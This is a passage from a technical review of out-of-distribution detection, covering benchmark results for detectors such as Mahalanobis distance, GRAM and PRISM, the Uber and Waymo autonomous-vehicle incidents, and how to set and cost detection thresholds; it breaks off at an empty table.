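Subtle outliers remain much harder to detect, and InterNeg detects them only as well as ASH, which trims the activations of an ordinary classifier. In another test, most of InterNeg's improvement over NegLabel came from the images it collected during use. Choosing better words alone raised average AUROC from 94.2% to 94.6%, and adding the collected images raised it to 97.4%. These images act as example outliers, so an image's score depends on which images came before it.

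### Asking a language model for outliers

A language model can suggest words that a dictionary search would miss. The EOE method gives a language model the class names and asks for other classes that might turn up. If the classes are dog and cat, the model could suggest "wolf". The detector then adds the suggestions to CLIP's list.

*Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a language model that also accepts images, with a method called MM-OOD. For subtle outliers, MM-OOD shows the model a typical photo from each class and asks for similar things that don't belong to any of the classes. This didn't work for extreme outliers, because the photos kept the model's suggestions too close to the ordinary classes. For those, MM-OOD first asks for distant classes using a text-only prompt, has an image generator create pictures of them, and shows these pictures to the model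 to get its final suggestions.

This procedure made little difference on extreme outliers. Averaged over four collections of ordinary photos (birds, cars, food and pets), MM-OOD had an AUROC of 99.56% and EOE had 99.51%. CLIP's largest similarity with a class name, which uses no suggestions, had 99.54%. The benefit was slightly clearer on the food photos, where MM-OOD had 99.75% and the largest similarity had 99.57%. With so little room for improvement, these tests can't show whether a language model's suggestions are worth the extra computation and complexity.

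### Distance in pretrained features

A detector can also use pretrained features without any words or class labels. DINO is a family of image networks that learn without labels by matching their outputs for different views of the same image. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) ran ordinary images through such networks and computed one mean and one covariance matrix for all the features. An image's outlier score is the Mahalanobis distance of its features from that mean.

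They compared this with their own method, ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the features and computes

T(z) = ‖g(z)‖² / κ(z)

where g is the slope of the log density at the features z, and κ measures how sharply that slope changes. If d features follow a standard normal distribution, g is −z and κ is d, so T is ‖z‖²/d. Ordinary inputs then have a T close to 1. The broken instrument that returned only average values would have a T of 0. ReSCOPED flags values of T that are rare among ordinary inputs, whether high or low, so it could catch this fault, which Mahalanobis distance misses.

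The table shows AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance with three sizes of DINOv3. The subtle outliers come from SSB-hard and NINCO, which contain photos of classes outside ImageNet-200.

| Network | CIFAR-10, outliers from SVHN | CIFAR-10, outliers from CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200, outliers from SSB-hard | ImageNet-200, outliers from NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | 99.7% | 86.4% | 71.4% | 70.0% |
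| DINOv3 base | 99.0% | 92.3% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| DINOv3 large | 98.3% | 97.0% | 86.5% | 90.8% |

Larger networks are much better at detecting subtle outliers and slightly worse at detecting house numbers, which were already easy. The choice of detector matters less as networks grow. On ImageNet-200, the average difference between the two methods shrinks from 9.3 percentage points with the small network to 0.5 with the large one.

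Older DINO networks detect CIFAR-100's similar photos better than house numbers, which reverses the usual order of difficulty. The AUROCs were 95.2% and 82.9% with the base size of DINOv2, and 89.5% and 76.1% with the original DINO.

For text, Barkley and colleagues used Qwen3, a family of language models, and averaged its internal activations over each sentence. CLINC150 contains requests to a virtual assistant, and its outliers are types of request that the assistant doesn't handle. SST contains sentences from film reviews, and its outliers come from other collections of text.

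| Language model | CLINC150 | SST |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (an older model) | 79.1% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 85.6% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 86.7% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 90.3% | 95.1% |

Larger models do better on CLINC150, but on SST the much older BERT beats every size of Qwen3. Even on CLINC150, the largest model's area under the precision–recall curve for outliers is only 68%, so false alarms would still be a problem.

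### Does scale solve the problem?

Li and colleagues are less optimistic about scale. They tested twelve networks, including ViT-G/14 DINOv2, which has about 1.1 billion parameters. Even an oracle trained on that network's features, with labelled examples of both ordinary data (ImageNet) and outliers (ImageNet-OOD), had an error (100% minus its AUROC) of over 5%. They attribute this error to features that don't distinguish the outliers from ordinary photos, and report that it falls extremely slowly as networks grow. The best real detector always did worse than the oracle, mainly because of irrelevant features.

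The measurements are consistent. DINOv3 large still has errors of 13.5% on SSB-hard and 9.2% on NINCO, both larger than the 5% that Li and colleagues consider unavoidable on their own test. Their results also show real detectors improving with scale, with the FPR95 of the maximum logit on ImageNet-OOD falling from 80.4% for a ResNet-50 to 44.8% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2.

The two papers report different rates of improvement, partly because they measure different things. From the small to the large DINOv3, the Mahalanobis error fell by about half on SSB-hard and by more than two thirds on NINCO. That error includes both missing features and irrelevant ones, whereas the slow progress that Li and colleagues describe concerns only missing features. Larger networks might therefore improve quickly by making existing differences easier to detect with a simple distance, while learning few new ones. Barkley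 and colleagues didn't train an oracle, so their results can't confirm this. The networks and test images also differ, so an oracle trained on DINOv3's features for ImageNet-OOD would give a fairer comparison.

The evidence supports using large pretrained networks, which Li and colleagues also call a useful intervention, but it doesn't suggest that scale alone will soon make subtle outliers easy to detect.

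### What "out-of-distribution" means after pretraining on the web

If "training data" includes pretraining data, few benchmark images are clearly out-of-distribution. CLIP's 400 million captioned training images almost certainly include wolves and aeroplanes, and DINOv3 was trained on about 1.7 billion images.

In practice, these detectors compare each input with a reference much narrower than the pretraining data, such as a list of class names or a sample of ordinary inputs supplied by the developer. A wolf is outside the task of a cat-and-dog classifier even if the pretrained network has seen thousands of wolves. Likewise, a request for a pasta recipe is ordinary English but outside a banking assistant's job. Pretrained models are well suited to recognising such inputs because they have already learned what distinguishes them from the task's usual inputs.

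A good benchmark result may be a poor guide to how well a model detects inputs unlike anything it has seen. Li and colleagues tested 54 networks and found that those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with many more classes, were much better at detecting the outliers in ImageNet-OOD, although their accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. The photos in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already trained on the supposedly unknown classes. Their pretraining had worked like outlier exposure with examples from the same classes as the test outliers.

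Barkley and colleagues do not report checking for similar overlap between DINOv3's pretraining data and their test images. A developer who needs to detect truly new things would have to test with inputs that can't have been in the pretraining data, such as photos of a machine part designed after the network was trained.

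## How well detectors do on near and far outliers in tests

Most papers that introduce a detector report that it beats earlier ones, but the papers seldom use the same test. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared the test data in more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent pattern. Some researchers had tuned their methods on the same outliers they used in the test. Others had used photos with obvious artefacts from resizing, so a detector could spot them without responding to what they showed.

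### The OpenOOD benchmark

OpenOOD v1.5, first released in 2023, runs about 40 methods through the same tests. It has four sets of ordinary photos, each with its own near and far outliers.

| Ordinary data | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 (scenes) |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
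| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-1K is the usual version of ImageNet, with 1,000 classes. OpenImage-O contains varied photos from another large collection.

Many detectors have settings, such as ODIN's temperature. OpenOOD chooses them using a separate set of outliers whose classes do not appear in the test. ODIN then loses its advantage over plain softmax confidence on near outliers. Its AUROC is 82.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.0% for softmax confidence, and 74.8% on ImageNet-1K, compared with 76.0%. Zhang and colleagues also corrected a mistake in the first version of OpenOOD, where some of the example outliers used for training came from the same classes as the test outliers.

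### Results on ImageNet

These are AUROCs on ImageNet-1K for a ResNet-50. The last row uses a network trained with AugMix, which adds altered copies of the photos to the training data.

| Score | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% |
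| ASH with AugMix | 82.2% | 96.1% |

All 26 methods in the main comparison on ImageNet-1K detected far outliers better than near ones. Progress was also faster on far outliers. ASH closes 71% of the gap between softmax confidence's AUROC and a perfect score on far outliers, but only 9% on near ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because earlier researchers designed and tested their methods mainly using far outliers.

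The best detector also depends on the network. Relative Mahalanobis distance is an input's distance to the nearest class minus its distance to the training data as a whole. With the ResNet-50, its AUROC was 77.0% on near outliers and 86.4% on far ones. With a ViT, it was 80.1% and 92.6%, which put the method second on the leaderboard in the paper's earlier version (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023).

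Results from 2026 are hardly better on ImageNet-1K, where InterNeg, which uses CLIP, has an AUROC of 82.2% on near outliers and 96.7% on far ones. The gain is clearer on ImageNet-200. OpenOOD's best result on near outliers there was 84.8%, from outlier exposure. Mahalanobis distance in the features of the large DINOv3 network averages 88.7% on the same two near-outlier sets, though the network's pretraining data may have included similar photos.

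### Groups drawn by difficulty

The gap on ImageNet is partly circular as evidence that subtle outliers are harder to detect, because Zhang and colleagues put the outlier sets that detectors found difficult in the near group. They used difficulty because ImageNet's classes are so varied that they found it hard to say what counts as near. For the two CIFAR benchmarks, they grouped outliers by content, with photos of objects in the near group and digits, textures and scenes in the far group.

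When outliers are sorted into near and far groups by how well detectors do on them, detectors will naturally do worse on the near group. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, test a new detector on the same groups and still describe near outliers as hard and far ones as easy.

As a rough check, the table compares the 19 OpenOOD methods that work on an already trained classifier and have published OpenOOD results on all four benchmarks. It gives the median difference between their AUROCs on far and near outliers.

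| Ordinary data | Basis of the groups | Median lead of far over near | Methods that did worse on far outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Content | 3.5 points | 1 of 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | Content | 0.6 points | 9 of 19 |
| ImageNet-200 | Detectors' results | 9.6 points | 1 of 19 |
| ImageNet-1K | Detectors' results | 16.3 points | 0 of 19 |

The large gaps between near and far outliers appear only in benchmarks that used detectors' results to sort the outlier sets into those groups. Sorting this way guarantees that the near group will be harder, but a gap of 16 points still means that some sets are much harder than others. It doesn't show whether they are harder because they resemble the training data. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, such as the size of the photos, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from the sorting.

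On CIFAR-100, softmax confidence detects near outliers, such as unfamiliar animals, better than far ones, such as handwritten digits. Its AUROC is 80.3% on near outliers and 77.8% on far ones, a difference much larger than the standard deviations across training runs (0.1 and 0.4 points). Energy and maximum logit also do better on near outliers, but by a smaller margin. Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbour and ViM do better on far outliers, so which kind is harder to detect depends on the score.

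### A test with independent groups

A better test would set the groups before anyone runs a detector. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) did this with 3.1 million images from an industrial sorting machine. Objects such as nuts, grains and bits of glass slide down a chute, and a camera photographs each one in mid-air against a blue background. Of the 444 classes, 387 are food.

MVTec AD, an existing test for factory inspection, has 5,354 images of 15 kinds of object and texture, and the detector has to tell good items from defective ones. Krumpl and colleagues consider such collections less suitable for testing whether a classifier can recognise new kinds of object, because they have few classes and only two labels, good and defective. The new collection has 53 classes of deliberately damaged items, such as pasta with drilled holes.

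Krumpl and colleagues trained classifiers for four tasks. The narrowest distinguish 7 classes of almond products or 12 varieties of wheat, and the broadest covers 324 kinds of undamaged food. For each task, they defined three groups of real outliers:

- **Near:** food that is not part of the task.
- **Far:** things that are not food, such as glass and stones.
- **Extreme:** photos from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places365 and Textures.

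The tests covered 22 detectors on a ResNet-18 and a small transformer. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four tasks and both networks. GRAM, an older method, checks how activations vary together in each layer and compares the pattern with that of the training data.

| Score | Near | Far | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 88.1% | 94.0% | 99.99% |
| ViM | 85.5% | 93.6% | 97.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 84.3% | 92.5% | 96.3% |
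| Mahalanobis | 82.3% | 87.8% | 92.2% |
| Softmax confidence | 79.9% | 85.9% | 81.0% |
| ASH (the better of two versions) | 78.9% | 85.7% | 75.3% |
| Energy | 77.6% | 84.7% | 69.3% |

All 22 detectors did worse on near outliers than on far ones, by a median of 6.6 percentage points. This is better evidence than the ImageNet results for the claim that subtle outliers are harder to detect, because nobody used detectors' scores to form the near and far groups.

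Fifteen of the 22 detectors did worse on extreme outliers than on far ones, and ten did worse on them than on near ones. The Energy detector, for example, is more likely to flag an unfamiliar grain than a landscape photo. The seven detectors that kept improving as outliers became more extreme include the first four in the table, all of which compare an input's features with those of the training data.

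This is plausibly because a wheat classifier's training doesn't determine what logits it gives an image of a landscape. The logits may happen to be large even when the landscape's features are unlike those of any grain.

### What the averages hide

The division into food and other things is only a rough guide to resemblance. For the almond task, Krumpl and colleagues looked for the classes that GRAM most often accepted. With the threshold set to accept 95% of almonds, it also accepted:

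- 93.4% of rye flakes (near)
- 79.4% of blanched peanuts (near)
- 90.6% of wood pellets (far)
- 57.6% of cigarette butts (far)
- 31.6% of one class of glass shards (far), which it confused with almond shells

A glass shard can have much the same outline as a piece of almond shell, so it is a subtle outlier in shape even though it isn't food. Errors on the wood pellets and cigarette butts are harder to explain, since people can easily tell these objects from almonds.

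The usual threshold would be too wasteful for a food company, which would have to throw away 5% of its good food. Krumpl and colleagues therefore also report FPR99, the share of outliers that pass when the threshold accepts 99% of ordinary items.

| Score | FPR99, near | FPR99, far | FPR99, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 54.6% | 36.9% | 0.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 65.5% | 57.9% | 39.0% |
| Softmax confidence | 87.8% | 82.5% | 75.8% |

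Even GRAM, with an AUROC of 94% on far outliers, lets more than a third of them through at this threshold.

### Extreme outliers for ordinary classifiers

The reversal could occur only in classifiers trained on such uniform images. To compare several fields, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, added an extreme group to OpenOOD. For CIFAR-10, this group consists of images from the sorting machine and microscope images of tissue from the medical collection MIDOG. These are some of the AUROCs for a ResNet-18.

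| Score | CIFAR-100 (near) | SVHN (far) | Sorting machine (extreme) | Tissue (extreme) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 87.2% | 91.3% | 81.4% | 89.0% |
| Energy | 86.2% | 91.3% | 78.4% | 89.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.9% | 92.8% | 89.2% | 91.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 83.6% | 91.4% | 95.3% | 88.7% |
| GRAM | 82.7% | 98.2% | 99.7% | 96.0% |
| PRISM | 88.4% | 95.8% | 100% | 98.4% |

Softmax confidence and energy are worse at detecting images of nuts and grains on a blue background than CIFAR-100's animals and vehicles. Even nearest-neighbour distance does slightly worse on them. So extreme outliers can also be harder to detect than subtle ones when the classifier is trained on everyday photos, though only for some scores and some extreme outliers.

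PRISM, the paper's own method, joins features from several depths of the network and finds the 512 directions in which ordinary inputs vary most. It then multiplies the Mahalanobis distance within those directions by the squared length of whatever lies outside them. The early layers record colours and simple textures, such as a blue background, which the last layer may have discarded because the classifier didn't need them.

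On ImageNet-1K, PRISM has the highest average of the 23 methods tested, 90.0%. That average gives near, far and extreme outliers equal weight, but on SSB-hard, one of the two near sets, PRISM has an AUROC of only 68.8%, compared with 75.5% for relative Mahalanobis distance. A detector that is mediocre on subtle outliers can therefore rank first if the benchmark adds an easy group.

### Known classes among the outliers

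Some images used as outliers in tests actually show known classes. Krumpl and colleagues describe two ways this happens in tests on ImageNet. An outlier class can overlap with a known one, as "hayfield" does with ImageNet's "hay". An outlier image can also happen to include a known object, such as an aeroplane in a photo labelled "sky".

Suppose 10% of the photos labelled as outliers show known classes. A perfect detector would give them the same scores as ordinary photos and give every real outlier a higher score. Its AUROC would be 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50%, or 95%. Its FPR95 would be 9.5%, because it would rightly accept 95% of the mislabelled photos and the test would count these as mistakes. A detector that rejected familiar objects could score better.

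NINCO and ImageNet-OOD are datasets meant to provide cleaner outliers for ImageNet. NINCO has 5,879 hand-selected photos from 64 classes. ImageNet-OOD is larger, with 31,807 photos from 637 classes, but less suitable for testing networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

Contamination can't explain all of the difficulty with near outliers. OpenOOD puts NINCO in the near group of its ImageNet tests because detectors did badly on it too. Krumpl and colleagues found that many of PRISM's remaining errors on OpenOOD involved real overlap between known and unknown classes. Others involved classes that are hard to tell apart, or an unfamiliar object that filled only a small part of an otherwise familiar scene.

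### Familiar classes that look different

OpenOOD's full-spectrum tests use the same outliers as its standard tests but add images such as blurred dogs and drawings of cats, which the detector must accept. The added images come from ImageNet-C, which contains photos with blur, noise and other corruptions; ImageNet-R, which contains ImageNet's classes in other styles; and ImageNet-V2, which contains newly collected photos.

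On ImageNet-1K, this lowers the AUROC of softmax confidence from 76.0% to 60.8% on near outliers and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far ones. Most methods lose more than 10 percentage points on near outliers. MOS, which first sorts classes into broader groups, drops the least, from 72.9% to 66.2%. SHE, which compares an input's features with a stored pattern for each class, has the best result on near outliers, at 69.7% with AugMix training.

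The fall is worse than it looks, because many of the images to accept are still ordinary photos. The test has 45,000 of those and about 50,000 altered or newly collected ones. AUROC against a mixture is the average of the AUROCs against its parts, weighted by their size, so

60.8% = 0.47 × 76.0% + 0.53 × AUROC against the added images

This gives about 47% for the added images alone. Judged by softmax confidence, a blurred or painted dog is slightly more likely to look like an outlier than a photo of a class the network never learned.

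Zhang and colleagues call this behaviour undesirable, because a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog unknown. A developer might disagree, because the classifier's accuracy falls from 76.2% to 54.4% in the full-spectrum test. Many of the images the detector is supposed to accept are therefore mislabelled, and rejecting those would prevent errors. The full-spectrum test is more suitable for a developer who wants to know whether an object belongs to a known class than for one who wants to know whether to trust the label.

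Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured how well detectors separate outliers from ordinary photos that a classifier labelled correctly, and from ordinary photos it got wrong. These two tasks favour different scores.

| Score | Outliers against correctly labelled photos | Outliers against mislabelled photos | Correctly labelled against mislabelled photos |
|---|---|---|---|
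| Softmax confidence | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

GRAM is no better than chance at finding the classifier's mistakes, so of the three detectors it comes closest to detecting only outliers. Softmax confidence is much better at finding mistakes but often fails to distinguish them from outliers.

### The effect of the training recipe

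Researchers usually compare detectors on one or two standard networks. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. Some were trained with altered photos or adversarial examples, and others with newer recipes meant to raise accuracy.

In these tests, more accurate classifiers detected outliers better, as earlier studies had suggested, but only up to the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, about 76%. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. This is stronger evidence that further accuracy brings no general improvement in detection than that it makes detection worse. Some detectors did get clearly worse on the most accurate networks, including ReAct and SCALE, a relative of ASH.

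A new training recipe can change the size of the activations that ReAct trims. In the comparison that introduced PRISM, energy averaged only 41.7% across ImageNet's near, far and extreme outliers. That comparison used a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe than OpenOOD's network, where energy had scored 75.9% on near outliers and 89.5% on far ones. Adding extreme outliers can't explain the whole difference, because energy would have averaged 55% on OpenOOD's network even if it had scored zero on them.

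Krumpl and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in AUROC came from each cause:

- **The group of outliers:** 34% of the variation. They used near, far and extreme groups, and a group of synthetic images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor.
- **The pairing of network and detector:** 21%. This is the part that depends on how well a particular detector suits a particular network, beyond the average quality of either.

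When they left out the near outliers, the share due to the pairing rose to 33%. Near outliers are hard for almost every combination, which hides some of the differences between detectors. The ImageNet groups here are OpenOOD's, so the 34% partly reflects how Zhang and colleagues drew them.

SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks, but its results varied widely. For networks trained in unusual ways, Krumpl and colleagues recommend methods based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbour, GRAM and relative Mahalanobis distance, because their results vary less. Otherwise, they advise developers to test detectors on their own network.

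### From everyday photos to factories and hospitals

The ranking of detectors changes even more between fields. The comparison that introduced PRISM also covers medical images, testing outliers for classifiers of tissue samples, video from inside the body and brain scans. The table shows average AUROCs over near, far and extreme outliers. MDSEns is a weighted sum of Mahalanobis distances from several layers, with weights that its developer tunes on real outliers.

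| Score | Everyday photos | Medical images | Food sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 81.5% | 57.8% | 73.1% |
| Energy | 70.1% | 55.1% | 67.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 86.0% | 75.5% | 92.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 80.8% | 83.5% | 95.3% |
| GRAM | 87.5% | 75.1% | 97.6% |
| MDSEns | 74.8% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| PRISM | 90.4% | 94.9% | 96.6% |

PRISM is the most consistent, though these results come from its own developers. MDSEns does best on medical images, but its AUROC on ImageNet-1K is only 54.4%. Krumpl and colleagues found that the best weights for its layers depend heavily on which outliers the developer uses to tune them. The early layers matter most for some medical images, while the deeper layers matter most for ImageNet.

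A field's average can also hide complete failures. GRAM has an AUROC of 99.4% on the brain scans and 36.5% on the video. In food sorting, energy has 94.1% on the task with 324 kinds of food but 26.1% on the wheat task, where it usually rates the outliers as more ordinary than the wheat. Reversing the score would raise its AUROC on wheat to 73.9% but lower it to 5.9% on the 324-food task.

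## From an outlier score to a safe decision

An outlier score prevents harm only if someone chooses a threshold and the system responds to each flag in a way that is safer than carrying on. In a fatal 2018 crash, a self-driving car's software registered an unknown object in the road but did not slow the car.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software classified the woman as the car approached her.

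| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
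| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. Without that record, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane for a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along that lane. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, none of its predictions put her fully in the car's path.

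"Other" meant an unknown object, so it worked like the "none of these" class that some developers add to a classifier. But the software was less cautious with unknown objects than with known ones. It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The constant switching between classes was another sign that something was wrong, but its only effect was to erase her tracking history.

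The car had enough time to stop. It was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Braking within those limits would have stopped the car in about 42 metres.

When the software finally detected an emergency, it waited one second before acting. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard when braking could only soften a collision, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator, who had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the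 car struck the woman at 39 mph.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it controlled the car. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The car's braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

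A better outlier score might not have saved her, given how the software treated unknown objects. Uber could also have foreseen the danger without a detector, since its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing away from a crosswalk. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a collision is unavoidable.

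### The San Francisco power cut

Stopping can also cause harm. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and driverless Waymo taxis stalled at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road.

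The outage was only partly an unfamiliar input. Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals, and its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. The number of dark signals was new, so the outage was closer to a collective anomaly, in which each part is unremarkable on its own.

A queue can grow quickly in these conditions. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If an outage raises the number of requests to 40 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another ten minutes.

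Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine *Fast Company*, reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. It also reports that one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and that people had to move about 60 cars by hand. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff who deal with each car separately may not be able to clear the jam.

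Waymo's remedy was to give its cars information about outages across a region, so that they need to ask less often.

### Why most alarms are false

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, because even a good detector's alarms are usually false when outliers are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an outlier and the false alarm rate is 5%. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are outliers, and 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary inputs trigger false alarms. If the detector catches 95% of the outliers, 95 of its 5,090 alarms are correct, or 1.9%. If it catches 40%, as with many subtle outliers, 40 of its 5,035 alarms are correct, or 0.8%.

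In general,

share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of inputs that are outliers, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. AUROC gives no hint of this problem because it doesn't depend on π.

A detector can be useful even when few of its alarms are correct. An alarm from the stronger detector makes an input 19 times as likely to be an outlier. The weaker detector's bigger fault is that the lack of an alarm is only weak evidence that an input is normal. When it doesn't flag an input, the chance that the input is an outlier falls only from 0.1% to 0.063%, compared with 0.005% for the stronger detector.

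Raising the threshold removes false alarms. The table shows the effect in the earlier example of two normal distributions, again with one outlier per 1,000 inputs.

| Gap between the means (d) | Alarms that are right, 5% false alarm rate | Outliers caught, 0.1% false alarm rate | Alarms that are right, 0.1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (subtle) | 0.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 46% | 32% |
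| 6 (extreme) | 2.0% | 99.8% | 50% |

With extreme outliers, the stricter threshold misses almost no outliers, and half the alarms are correct. With subtle ones, it misses more than 98% of the outliers, and more than 98% of the remaining alarms are still false.

Continuous monitoring produces many false alarms, even when the false alarm rate is low. A car that scores ten images a second with a false alarm rate of 0.1% will raise a false alarm about every 100 seconds. The developer can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, but neighbouring images look alike, so a detector that is wrong about one will often be wrong about the next. Waiting also leaves less time to react, as Uber's one-second delay did.

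### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal methods turn the usual practice of setting the threshold from held-out ordinary inputs into a guarantee. The detector scores n held-out ordinary inputs and then compares each new input with them:

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

To limit false alarms to 5%, the system flags a new input when p is 5% or less. With 99 held-out inputs, this happens when at most four of them score as high as the new one.

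The guarantee follows from counting ranks. If the new input is ordinary and comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 5% chance of being in the top five, or less if some scores are tied. This is true of any detector, however its scores are distributed. The number of held-out inputs, n, limits how strict the threshold can be, because p is never below 1/(n + 1). A false alarm rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 held-out inputs.

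The guarantee is narrower than it sounds:

- **It covers only false alarms.** A detector that gives every input a random score satisfies it, and catches 5% of outliers.
- **It is an average over possible held-out sets.** With 99 held-out inputs, the false alarm rate of one particular threshold typically differs from 5% by about 2 percentage points. With 9,999, it differs by about 0.2.
- **It is also an average over inputs.** If 90% of a camera's photos show daytime scenes and 10% show night scenes, false alarm rates of 1% by day and 41% by night average out at 5%.

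The guarantee fails when ordinary inputs change. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the new scans come from a different source than the held-out ones, and the detector might flag nearly all of them. The guarantee also fails if the developer calibrates on the training data, because a network often gives unusually low outlier scores to examples it has trained on, so new inputs exceed the threshold too often.

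A developer can keep up with gradual change by recalibrating the threshold on recent inputs, but these may include outliers. Suppose 10% of recent inputs are outliers, and the detector correctly scores all of them above every ordinary input. A threshold that flags the top 5% would still miss half of the outliers, which is another case of masking.

### Weighing the two errors

A 5% false alarm rate is only a convention, and a better threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose a company spends £5 to check each flagged item and loses £10,000 for each outlier it misses, or £100 in a less serious case. The table shows the total cost for 100,000 items, including 100 outliers, assuming that a check always prevents the harm.

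| Policy | Each miss costs £10,000 | Each miss costs £100 |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | £1,000,000 | £10,000 |
| Check what the 40% detector flags | £625,175 | £31,175 |
| Check what the 95% detector flags | £75,450 | £25,950 |
| Check everything | £500,000 | £500,000 |

When misses are expensive, the stronger detector is well worth using even though 98% of its alarms are false, but the weaker one is worse than checking everything. When misses are cheap, the company should use neither detector at this threshold.

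The underlying rule is to check an item when

probability that it is an outlier × cost of a miss > cost of a check

If a miss costs £10,000, that means checking any item with a probability of being an outlier above 0.05%. The items that the weaker detector passes have a probability of 0.063%, so the company should check those too. The rule requires an estimate of how common outliers are, which is partly a guess for outliers that nobody has seen before.

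### How much to reject

In *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic*, Meiri, Dubin and colleagues (2025) measured how different thresholds affect a classifier of internet traffic. The classifier labelled traffic as harmless or malicious with 98% accuracy, but this fell to 73% when the test included unfamiliar malware. They then let two detectors, ODIN and GradBP, reject part of the traffic. GradBP scores an input by how large a correction the network would make if it continued training on that input.

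| Share of traffic rejected | Outliers rejected (ODIN) | Ordinary traffic rejected (ODIN) | Accuracy on the rest (ODIN) | Outliers rejected (GradBP) | Ordinary traffic rejected (GradBP) | Accuracy on the rest (GradBP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
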